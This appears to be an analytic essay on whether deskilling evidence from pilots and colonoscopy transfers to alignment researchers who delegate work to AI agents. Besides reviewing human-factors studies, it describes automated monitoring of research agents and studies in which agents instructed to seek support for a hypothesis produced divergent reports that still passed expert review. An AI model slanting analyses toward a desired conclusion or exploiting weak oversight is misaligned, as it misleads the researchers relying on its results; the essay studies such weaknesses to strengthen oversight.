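# Where analogies from cockpit and clinic automation fail for alignment research

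## The argument from cockpits and clinics

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. AI systems now carry out part of this research. Several authors have warned that people who delegate such work may lose the skills they need to check it. The warning is based on an analogy with older occupations, namely pilots who fly with an autopilot, operators who watch over automated plants, and doctors who examine patients with software that marks suspicious tissue. The argument is that people who work with automation can get worse at doing the task without it, so alignment researchers, who are starting to work with automation, can expect the same and might borrow the remedies that airlines use.

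### Bainbridge's irony

The argument is older than the systems it now concerns. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. It starts with a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means checking that the machine works and taking over when it does not.

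An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skill at the controls. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills, especially fine timing, fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time only watching may handle the plant like a beginner. The operator also has to work out what has gone wrong, which takes knowledge of how the process behaves. People build up this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, and they retrieve it well only if they retrieve it often (Bainbridge gives the example of a subject passed in a school exam and not thought about since). When the operator has to step in, something has probably failed already, and the situation calls for more skill than an ordinary shift does.

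Monitoring automation is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. She also argued that if a designer installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for a decision, the human monitor has, in principle, no standard for accepting or rejecting what the computer decides.

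Two more observations in her paper are relevant to research. Former manual operators monitored the first automated plants, and Bainbridge noted a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the largest investment in operator training. As remedies, she suggested a short period of manual control in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, practice on a simulator. She thought training could teach only general strategies for unforeseen faults.

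### Three ways to miss an error

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse after a machine takes over the task. It shows in how well the person does the task without the automation. A newcomer who never learned the task because the machine always did it has not been deskilled, but may perform just as badly when the automation fails.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice, or to miss problems it fails to flag. It can occur without any loss of skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that experts also show the bias and that training and instructions had not prevented it.

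The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty of stepping in after watching a process rather than running it. Here too the person's skill may be intact, but they lack a grasp of the current situation. Bainbridge observed that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for what the process was doing. At takeover, the moment when control or judgement passes from the automation back to a person, someone who must act at once has no time to prepare this way.

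These problems can all lead to the same missed error, so they are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. Regular practice should help a reviewer whose competence has faded, but it may do little for a competent reviewer who defers to the machine.

### How much of the research AI does now

Alignment research covers different activities. Some researchers alter how a model is trained and measure whether its behaviour changes. Others study the computations inside a model, or build tests meant to expose a system that behaves well only when observed. Others work on definitions and arguments, such as what would count as evidence that a system is safe. Eventually somebody has to combine the results into an overall safety assessment, a judgement of how likely a given system is to be dangerously misaligned.

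In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe using AI agents to automate a growing share of alignment research as a leading proposal for aligning systems far more capable than people. These research agents carry out tasks over many steps, such as writing code, running experiments and reporting results. Bowkis and colleagues criticise the plan, arguing that alignment research includes many tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement errs systematically. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" toward an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

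No laboratory appears to have published a figure for alignment research alone. The closest is an index in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which covers all of the company's AI research and development (R&D), most of it aimed at more capable models. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the details. The index rates AI involvement from AL0 (none) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", doing most of the task under supervision after a person gives a general instruction. Anthropic put 26% of its AI R&D at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% at AL3 or above. It found no full autonomy in the work it measured. The figures are self-reported and come from Anthropic's internal records, including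 Slack messages.

Two more figures give a faint hint about safety work in particular. Mint reports that in one sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for AI R&D went to safety, compared with about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven R&D. If the AI-driven work is part of the total, then AI drove roughly twice as large a share of the safety computing as of the computing overall. The evidence is weak because it covers only one week, both figures are rounded, and Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the same computing as going to safety monitoring, which need not be research.

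Newer and more independent evidence on the general picture comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal work and published its findings on November 5, 2026. According to The Indian Express, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as research assistants. Staff with access to the most capable internal model thought themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but this figure comes from informal polls and interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that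 METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this. In a reply published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make checking harder. He also read METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

So people still do part of the work, but their part has begun to look like the job Bainbridge described. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. One automated system checks their actions beforehand, and another flags some 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. This monitoring looks for dangerous behaviour, so it could miss a mistaken research result. The Decoder reports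 that human review of code has become the bottleneck at the company. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* summarises an employment study published by Anthropic, in which an engineer spoke of "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

The same study is relevant to Bainbridge's worry about later generations. Junior employees fell from 21% to 14% of Anthropic's technical staff after early 2025, and from 27% to 9% of its technical hires, while hiring managers came to stress autonomy and judgement over specific technical expertise. The company tripled in size within a year, so the falling shares do not imply a hiring freeze. Still, if people acquire judgement by doing lower-level work first, a smaller fraction of the staff is now acquiring it that way.

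### Who draws the comparison

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in general. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer": prolonged use of the systems being supervised weakens the attention and critical judgement that supervision requires. Their evidence includes research on experienced software developers who trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do and assumed that code was correct once it passed its tests. Their position paper proposes, among other measures, interfaces that slow users down at important points, rotating supervisors, and preserving supervisors' domain skills. The paper does not focus on alignment research.

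Margondai, Rader and colleagues are more cautious, and consider it an open question whether generative AI erodes people's unaided ability. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), they call aviation the "best-established template" for what automation does to skill, but say the clinical evidence consists of one contested observational study of colonoscopy.

Gan and Gan come closest to alignment research. They model an organisation that lets its own ability to check work decline because an automated checker works well, and they name the review of AI-produced research as one possible application. They take the danger seriously, but they acknowledge that the records from clinics and aviation concern ordinary automation, which "does not establish this application". This is a fair assessment, because the evidence comes from a different kind of work and still has to be connected to alignment research.

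### The argument in five premises

Skills fade with disuse, but the analogy also requires alignment research to resemble flying or endoscopy in the respects that made this loss harmful there and let people detect and repair it. At least five such respects matter.

1. **The work follows stable procedures.** A pilot will land next year much as last year. The skill that practice preserves is then the one an emergency will demand, and an instructor knows what to drill.
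2. **A recognisable moment calls for takeover.** The autopilot disconnects or an alarm sounds, and the crew knows that its own skill must now carry the flight.
3. **Ground truth exists for scoring people and tools.** Ground truth is an answer independent of the worker's and the tool's opinion, such as a laboratory's finding on a piece of tissue. With it, a hospital can discover that a doctor has got worse or that the software has, and the doctor can learn from mistakes.
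4. **The tool is separate from the thing worked on and fails without intent.** Detection software is no part of the patient. When it misses a growth, the miss is a malfunction and serves no aim.
5. **The supervisor monitors a familiar process.** A captain has flown hundreds of approaches and knows what a normal one looks like.

The argument concludes that researchers who delegate will lose the skill they need, and that aviation's remedies (regular work by hand, simulator sessions and periodic tests without the automation) would protect it. One American rule, which Gan and Gan cite, bars airline pilots from service unless they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the preceding 90 days. A counterpart for researchers could be a quota of experiments or reviews done without AI. But researchers could be losing a skill that such a quota would not preserve, so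 the first claim could be true and the second false.

Papers that use the comparison do not usually state these premises. Gan and Gan are a partial exception. Their framework explicitly assumes that the class of errors is specified, that the organisation recognises the loss of the checker, and that the errors do not depend on the organisation's current ability to catch them.

### When a difference matters

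In Bainbridge's account, the machine does the task, the person stops practising and loses the skill, and then a situation arises that the machine cannot handle and the person must. Any two occupations differ in countless ways, but a difference is relevant here only if it changes one of these steps or the chance that practice would restore the skill.

A driver has followed satellite navigation for years and can no longer cross her own city without it. She warns a friend who has bought a handheld navigator for hiking that the same will happen to him. It doesn't matter that he walks and she drives, because she lost her way-finding by letting a device choose the turns. If his device shows only his position and he still picks the route from a map, he keeps practising, and the warning is weaker. If the hills have no signposts and nobody to ask, he forgets no faster than she did but is in more trouble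 when the battery dies, so the warning is stronger. If the paths shift every winter, the warning still holds but the remedy changes, because memorising routes would have helped the driver, while the hiker needs to learn to read terrain.

Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time, but do worse under time pressure. An alignment researcher who doubts a result can often spend a day on it, which a pilot on final approach cannot do. Her warning about people having to take over from automation in a hurry therefore applies less strongly to alignment research. Her warning about fading knowledge still applies, because fading depends on how often people use what they know, not on how quickly they must answer.

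The argument's conclusion can still be true if a premise is false. For example, if alignment research lacks ground truth, researchers might lose their skill just as pilots do and have no way to notice.

Reassuring analogies have to pass the same test. Margondai and colleagues cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. One could argue from calculators to research agents as readily as from autopilots. They suggest a relevant difference may be that earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts, whereas generative systems take over the composing too. They call this a hypothesis with early and methodologically limited support.

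## What the studies of pilots and doctors found

The evidence that automation erodes skill comes mainly from flight simulators and colonoscopy clinics. It supports a narrower claim than the usual warning to alignment researchers. Skills decline when people stop using them, some much faster than others. But most of the studies cannot separate the effect of automation from other reasons for being out of practice, and the best-known clinical result may not show a loss of skill at all.

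### Flying a 747 without help

Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation now does some of their tasks. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) examined which of these tasks pilots could still do. They built on a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch and two colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

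Casner and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots into a NASA simulator. All were volunteers, and they averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. A copilot working with the researchers did whatever the pilot asked but never pointed out a mistake.

To test hand-flying, the researchers had the pilots follow a programmed route in three ways: with the autopilot on, by hand with a flight director (a display showing which control movements to make), and by hand from the basic instruments alone. On the arrival, pilots strayed by more than 10 knots from 8% of their assigned speeds with the autopilot, 23% with the flight director and 15% on basic instruments. These differences were not statistically significant, and the pilots almost never left the assigned course. Only 2 of the 16 said they even sometimes practised with all the aids off, so the skill had survived with little practice. They did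 less well in the missed approach, when the crew abandons a landing and climbs away, missing 2 of 32 assigned speeds in one hand-flown condition and 12 of 32 in the other.

The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and moves the flight on from one leg to the next. None of them practised this. Nearly all could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it. But 4 of the 16 failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, 7 misplaced the point at which to abandon the approach, 3 descended below the permitted minimum, and 6 flew the wrong heading afterwards. Four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Only one completed the exercise without an error of this sort. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots remembered how to work the equipment, but no longer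 checked regularly where they were and what had to happen next.

The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that announces such failures. Pilots nearly always remarked that something looked wrong, but often did not follow it up. When one altimeter was faulty, 5 of the 16 pilots never compared it with the others, and all 5 drifted off their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots trusted the readings until the stall warning went off, and half of the group set it off four times or more. Pilots who said they practiced with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better on any of the failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover a few familiar faults and not carry over to others.

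An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the navigation computer running, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 5% without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76). Casner and colleagues think that pilots who keep following what the automation does retain more skill than those who stop. But the same figures would appear if weaker navigators found it harder to keep their minds on the flight, and correlations from 16 people are imprecise.

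A more serious weakness is that nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, and the study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation. The study inferred a loss of skill from the pilots' low scores and their recollection of thorough early training. But three of the 16 did not recall much early training in recognising puzzling instrument readings, so they may never have been good at it.

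### Recent practice and precision

*The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) measured the effect of practice more directly, in 66 Boeing 737 pilots at one airline. Just after a routine licence check, each pilot flew a simulated approach in cloud and crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held their airspeed more steadily. The correlation with airspeed variation was −0.44 after allowing for total flying hours, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the remaining differences between pilots on this measure. Total flying hours did not correlate significantly with any aspect of performance. Career hours in older, less automated aircraft correlated with how pilots moved the controls, but not with how accurately they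 held the flight path.

These effects are modest. Ebbatson compared about seventy measures of performance with recent practice and found 12 significant correlations, when chance alone would produce three or four. None of the pilots had failed the licence check, and examiners rated 78% of them as desirable at hand-flying and the rest as tolerable.

Long-haul crews are a useful comparison because they make few landings. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains, who had averaged 3.4 landings in the preceding 30 days, with 30 short-haul first officers, who had averaged 16.6. The airline assigned all but two of the pilots to the study at random, so the sample was not made up of confident volunteers. Each pilot landed by hand on basic instruments after the researchers disabled the autopilot.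 Seven of the captains (26%) strayed outside the limits for a licence test, compared with 2 of the first officers (7%), although the captains had more than four times as many flying hours. But the captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so lack of recent practice is not the only possible explanation.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. To separate the effects of rank and fleet, they compared four groups: captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Fleet was the strongest predictor of performance, with long-haul pilots doing worse. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience, experience on the aircraft type or time since flight school.

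Both comparisons are between pilots who land often and pilots who land rarely, and they show that hand-flying skill fades when pilots seldom use it. Automation is one reason pilots seldom fly by hand, and a schedule of long flights is another. Veillette (1995) comes closer to isolating the effect of automation. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, he found that pilots accustomed to automated aircraft strayed further from the ideal flight path than a comparison group did. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and they fell below the standard for an airline licence. Haslbeck and colleagues add that pilots in Gillen's research had overrated their own skill.

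These results seem to contradict Casner and colleagues, who found that pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. The way the researchers counted errors may partly explain the difference. Casner and colleagues recorded a course error only when the needle of the course indicator reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck and colleagues applied the licensing limit of one dot on the scale. A pilot could therefore lose some precision without Casner and colleagues recording an error.

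In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), citing a rise in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand in training and in ordinary service. Gan and Gan report that in 2016 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General concluded that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often pilots fly by hand, and had no process to ensure that pilots trained to monitor automation stay proficient without it. The FAA therefore had little means of knowing whether its advice had changed anything.

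The American rule of three landings in 90 days does not fill this gap. The long-haul captains in Haslbeck and colleagues' study, all from a European airline, averaged more than three landings a month, and a quarter of them still strayed outside licence limits. American rules for nuclear reactor operators require more. According to Gan and Gan, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter to keep active status, and must also pass an operating test every year.

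### Detection software in the bowel clinic

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box around anything suspicious in the camera's picture. A doctor's skill is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one lab-confirmed adenoma. Adenomas are precancerous polyps, and patients whose doctors have higher detection rates tend to develop fewer cancers afterwards.

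*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes the most cited evidence of deskilling, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues. Polish specialists who had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies received detection software that was available on some days and not on others. In the three months before it arrived, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, a drop of about a fifth.

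The experts probably didn't forget how to recognise an adenoma so quickly, especially as they still examined some patients without the software. Budzyń and colleagues' explanation is that continuous exposure to AI can make doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it. If this is right, the doctors could still do the task well but put in less effort and attention.

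Margondai and colleagues list other researchers' published criticisms of the study by Budzyń and colleagues. Only 19 endoscopists took part. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, so readers cannot tell whether the doctors had started to hurry. The number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classes the result as a "signal", a category for findings that rest on one study or on a design open to other explanations.

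Yuichi Mori, one of Budzyń's co-authors, has said more studies are needed to confirm the effect, and he helped run one. For *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 examinations in each phase. Seven were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and six had done more than 1,000. Pedersen and colleagues measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

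| Endoscopists | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors were more likely to find a polyp while the software was running, with odds 1.43 times the original (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.84) after adjustment for differences between patients. The group's 36.3% detection rate in the last phase, after the software was removed, comes from a change in who did the examinations rather than a lasting gain. The three doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start did only 14 to 25 examinations each in that phase. If all seven doctors had kept their original rates, this change alone would have put the group at about 36%. When Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, the odds after removal were 1.03 times the original,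 practically no change.

The experienced doctors showed no clear effect in either direction. After the software was removed, their odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their original odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in the Polish study corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.73, just outside that range. A lasting loss of that size is therefore unlikely among these doctors, but a loss half as large would fit the data. Of all 13 endoscopists, six did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two stayed the same.

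The Polish study tested doctors who still used the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian study tested doctors who had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear some time after doctors stop using the software. They mention an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when the software was on. This habit might explain the Polish result, and it could wear off. If so, a clinic that gives up its software would have less reason to worry than one that keeps it and occasionally has to work without it.

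The studies also used different measures. The Norwegian doctors estimated a polyp's size by comparing it with an instrument in the picture, and no laboratory had to confirm what they found. Pedersen and colleagues think that beginners may overestimate size, which could partly explain why the inexperienced group outscored the experienced one in every phase. Polyps under 5 millimetres did not count, so the trial could not detect a decline in spotting them. Many of the Norwegian patients had inflammatory bowel disease, including a quarter of the inexperienced doctors' cases at the start and 15% at the end.

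The trial also had no group that worked without the software throughout. For the inexperienced doctors, about 17 months passed on average between the first phase and the last, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues summarise. In that study, detection without the software did not decline after the software was introduced, and doctors who already had high detection rates improved faster. To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign experienced doctors to work with or without the software, then test both groups unaided at intervals.

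### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Most of these pilots and doctors had the skill before the automation arrived. Casner and colleagues point out that their reassuring result about hand-flying depends on this, and may no longer hold if airlines cut back initial training in basic handling. Bainbridge worried about the same problem in later generations of plant operators.

Researchers need different tests for skills that people have lost and skills that they never acquired. They can detect a loss by comparing people with their own earlier performance. Lenharo mentions a study of accountants who, after using an automated accounting system for more than a decade, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks without it. Beginners have no earlier performance, so researchers have to compare beginners who learned in different ways. The remedies differ too, because a short refresher can restore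 a lost skill but cannot replace training that never took place.

Two studies made this kind of comparison and got opposite results. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies that each of six Polish endoscopists performed after training. Three had trained with detection software and three without. Those who had trained with the software found an adenoma in 35.5% of examinations, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also seem to have inspected the bowel for longer, about nine minutes compared with eight, though over a third of the times are missing. Orzeszko and colleagues think these doctors learned to look more thoroughly because of the software's frequent alerts.

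This is weak evidence, even though it covers 6,000 patients, because only three doctors trained each way. Endoscopists differ a great deal in how often they find polyps. In the first phase of the Norwegian trial, one experienced doctor found a larger polyp in 12% of examinations and another in 37%, though differences between their patients account for some of the gap. Three naturally careful doctors in one group could have produced the whole difference that Orzeszko and colleagues found.

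Lenharo describes an experiment by researchers at Anthropic that found the opposite. They gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted a randomly chosen half to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was especially clear on questions about diagnosing errors in code, which someone checking an AI's work has to do. The quiz came right after a single task, so the experiment does not show what months of such work would do.

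One likely reason for the difference is that the endoscopy tool left more of the work to the learner. The trainee endoscopists still steered the camera and inspected the bowel themselves, while a box on the screen marked things they might have missed. A coding assistant can write the code, so the engineer has less reason to work out why it runs or fails. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish this explanation. But if it is right, newcomers to alignment research would learn more from an AI system that criticises their experiments than from one that designs and runs the experiments for them.

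### What the studies needed

All of these researchers studied a task that people could repeat. Ebbatson's simulator could be reset to the same starting position, and both members of a crew flew the same approach in the same weather. Patients differ, but the clinical researchers had thousands of examinations of the same kind and could partly adjust for age, sex and reason for referral.

The researchers could also observe people working without the tool. Casner and colleagues switched off the automation, the Polish clinics had days without the software, and the Norwegian clinics removed it. Finally, the researchers measured performance by standards that people in the field accepted, such as the limits in a licence test or a laboratory's findings on tissue. Ebbatson had a second examiner rate 16 of the flights independently, and the two examiners agreed almost perfectly on which pilots flew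 well.

Testing alignment researchers this way would require research tasks that can be set repeatedly at the same difficulty, researchers who will do them without AI, and agreement on which answers are right.

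## Research does not follow stable procedures

Airlines can keep pilots in practice because landing an aircraft is much the same task from year to year. Landing follows a stable procedure, which is a fixed sequence of steps for a recurring task, with a known list of ways it goes wrong and a known correction for each. The crew lowers the flaps and wheels at set points and holds a set speed. If the aircraft strays beyond set limits, they abandon the approach and climb away.

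### What practice rules count

Several of aviation's safeguards depend on this stability. Crews use checklists so that they don't have to rely on memory for steps that never change, and they have separate checklists for known failures such as an engine fire. Pilots must also train and pass a test for a type rating, which qualifies them to fly one model of aircraft, because procedures differ between models but hardly at all within one. Surgery has borrowed the checklist. Under the World Health Organization's version, the team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the theatre to check details such as who the patient is and whether any instruments are missing. Patients vary more than runways do, but appendix operations are still recognisably alike.

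Recency rules, such as three takeoffs and landings within 90 days, set a minimum amount of recent practice. Gan and Gan report that under American rules, a reactor operator who has worked too few shifts must complete 40 hours of supervised duties before resuming. The rules also require operators to practise specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where needed. The regulator can write such rules because it knows what a shift involves and which abnormal events to specify.

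All these rules depend on a unit of practice that somebody can count. The count protects people only if the practised landings resemble each other and the one a pilot may someday have to make without help. An alignment researcher could also log three experiments in 90 days, but very different work would count equally. One experiment might be an afternoon spent rerunning a standard test on a new model, while another might take two months and end with the discovery that the measurement meant nothing.

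### Skills, rules and knowledge

In 1983 Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial plant operators, distinguished three levels of behaviour that help explain the difference.

- **Skill-based behaviour** runs without conscious attention, as when a cyclist keeps her balance or a pilot holds the wings level.
- **Rule-based behaviour** starts when a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule for it, such as the steps for an engine fire.
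- **Knowledge-based behaviour** is what remains when no rule fits. The person has to decide on a goal, reason from an understanding of how the system works, and test a plan in thought or by trial.

The levels describe how someone does a task, so the same task can change level with practice. A learner driver reasons about the clutch, and a year later no longer thinks about it.

The autopilot took over much of the skill-based work of holding a course and altitude. The flight management computer took over rule-based work, such as turning to the next heading at a given point. Crews kept the knowledge-based work of dealing with faults the designers had not foreseen. A rule that counts landings mainly makes pilots practice skill-based work. The pilots Casner and colleagues studied had more trouble with navigation and odd instrument readings than with hand-flying, so even in aviation, such a rule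 leaves out some of the skills pilots are most likely to lose.

Research has hardly any skill-based work comparable to handling an aircraft. It has some rule-based work, such as launching a training run or computing a standard score. Much of the rest is knowledge-based, such as deciding what to measure, whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug, and what to try next. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that choosing a problem is hard to specify formally. In their example from battery research, an AI system can propose materials with whatever property a chemist asks for, but the chemist has to judge whether conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture is currently holding batteries back.

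Bisht and colleagues also argue that published papers omit much of what experienced scientists know, including which published methods need undocumented adjustments and which ideas several groups have tried and dropped. Someone has to write this knowledge down before it can go into a checklist. Bisht and colleagues limit their argument to the natural sciences and exempt mathematics, where a proof checker can give a result in seconds. Alignment research probably falls in between, because many of its experiments are software and run quickly, but people still have to interpret the results.

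Research agents also take over different work than autopilots do. They write and debug code, and they can choose measures and interpret results too. A researcher who delegates all of this loses practice at the knowledge-based level, which cockpit automation left to the crew. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all of an agent's possible actions and failures in advance, because developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions. The researcher therefore has no complete list of faults to fall back on, so the warning from aviation understates the risk.

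### One dataset, many analyses

If data analysis had a stable procedure, competent people given the same question and data would do roughly the same thing. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) tested this by asking 61 analysts in 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Every team had the same records, covering 2,053 players and 146,028 player-referee pairs, and the teams commented on one another's methods before submitting their final analyses.

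Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant bias. The estimated odds of a red card for dark-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those for light-skinned players, with a median of 1.31. The teams used 21 different combinations of variables to adjust for other differences between players. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and their ratings of one another's work did not readily explain the spread in estimates.

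The teams may have disagreed partly because the question can be read in two ways. It could mean whether dark-skinned players receive more red cards, or whether referees treat them differently from light-skinned players who play in the same position and foul as often. Only the second reading calls for adjustments. But turning a loose question into a precise one is part of a researcher's job, and the teams had no standard procedure for doing it.

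Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test in brain imaging. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* reports that seventy teams received scans of 108 people making risky decisions and had to answer yes or no to nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. According to *The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the project, the share of teams answering yes was 84% for one hypothesis, about 6% for at least two, and between 22% and 37% for five others. At 37%, two teams picked at random would contradict each other nearly half the time. At 6%, they would do so about one time in nine, so the teams agreed fairly well on some hypotheses. The commentary adds that the yes-or-no format increases disagreement, since two teams with similar results can fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

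AI agents disagree in much the same way. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents analyse the soccer data and two other datasets, one of them from METR's trial of AI assistance for programmers. They told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, which removed much of the ambiguity in the soccer question. Of 4,946 analyses, 3,303 passed an automated check for valid methods, and even these reached conflicting conclusions. On a question about television news and political views, the valid estimates ranged from negative to positive. Some of this spread was deliberate, because Bertran and colleagues instructed some agents to look for support for the hypothesis. Agents given the strongest version of this instruction found support 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told the hypothesis was implausible.

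The agents agreed much more closely when they had a procedure to follow. Bertran and colleagues gave some of them the written method of one research team from the original soccer study and let them depart from it when they saw reason to. These agents' estimates clustered around that team's result.

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) found the same pattern with 150 agents and six hypotheses about trading in a stock-market fund. In the clearest case, agents estimated how fast trading volume had changed. The middle half of their estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, and 95% of the variation came from whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares, a choice that no procedure had settled. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most a quarter of a point. The choice of measure explained much less of the variation for some other hypotheses.

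Agreement between research agents can mislead the person supervising them. Gao and Xiao found that different models favour different measures, and that agents explore a narrower range of methods than human teams do. A laboratory that relies on one model might see consistent results and conclude that the method is settled. Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread in results. The spread shrank substantially when agents saw the five top-rated reports, but largely because they imitated those reports.

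A reader of the finished report may not notice the problem either. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned different beliefs often reported opposite conclusions from the same data, yet 78% of their reports passed review by a majority of independent human experts. The reviewers had no fixed procedure to check the reports against, so to object they would have had to think of other analyses the agent could have run.

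Gao and Xiao propose turning part of this judgement into a routine. One agent lists the defensible choices in a published study, a second rates their validity, a third runs the valid combinations and a fourth reviews the work. Gao and Xiao tried this on ten published papers at a cost of tens of dollars each. The method could reveal overlooked choices, and the agents caught the substantive errors before human reviewers did by checking one another's work. But in three of the ten papers, the second agent rated the paper's own main choice as invalid, and someone still has to decide whether the agent or the paper is right.

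None of these datasets came from alignment research, where I expect less disagreement. Nobody can replay the soccer matches, but an alignment researcher can often settle a dispute by running another experiment. Some disagreement would remain because she still has to choose the prompts, decide which answers count as deceptive and pick a model for comparison.

### A year away from work

Suppose a pilot and an interpretability researcher, who studies the computations inside AI models, both return to work after a year away.

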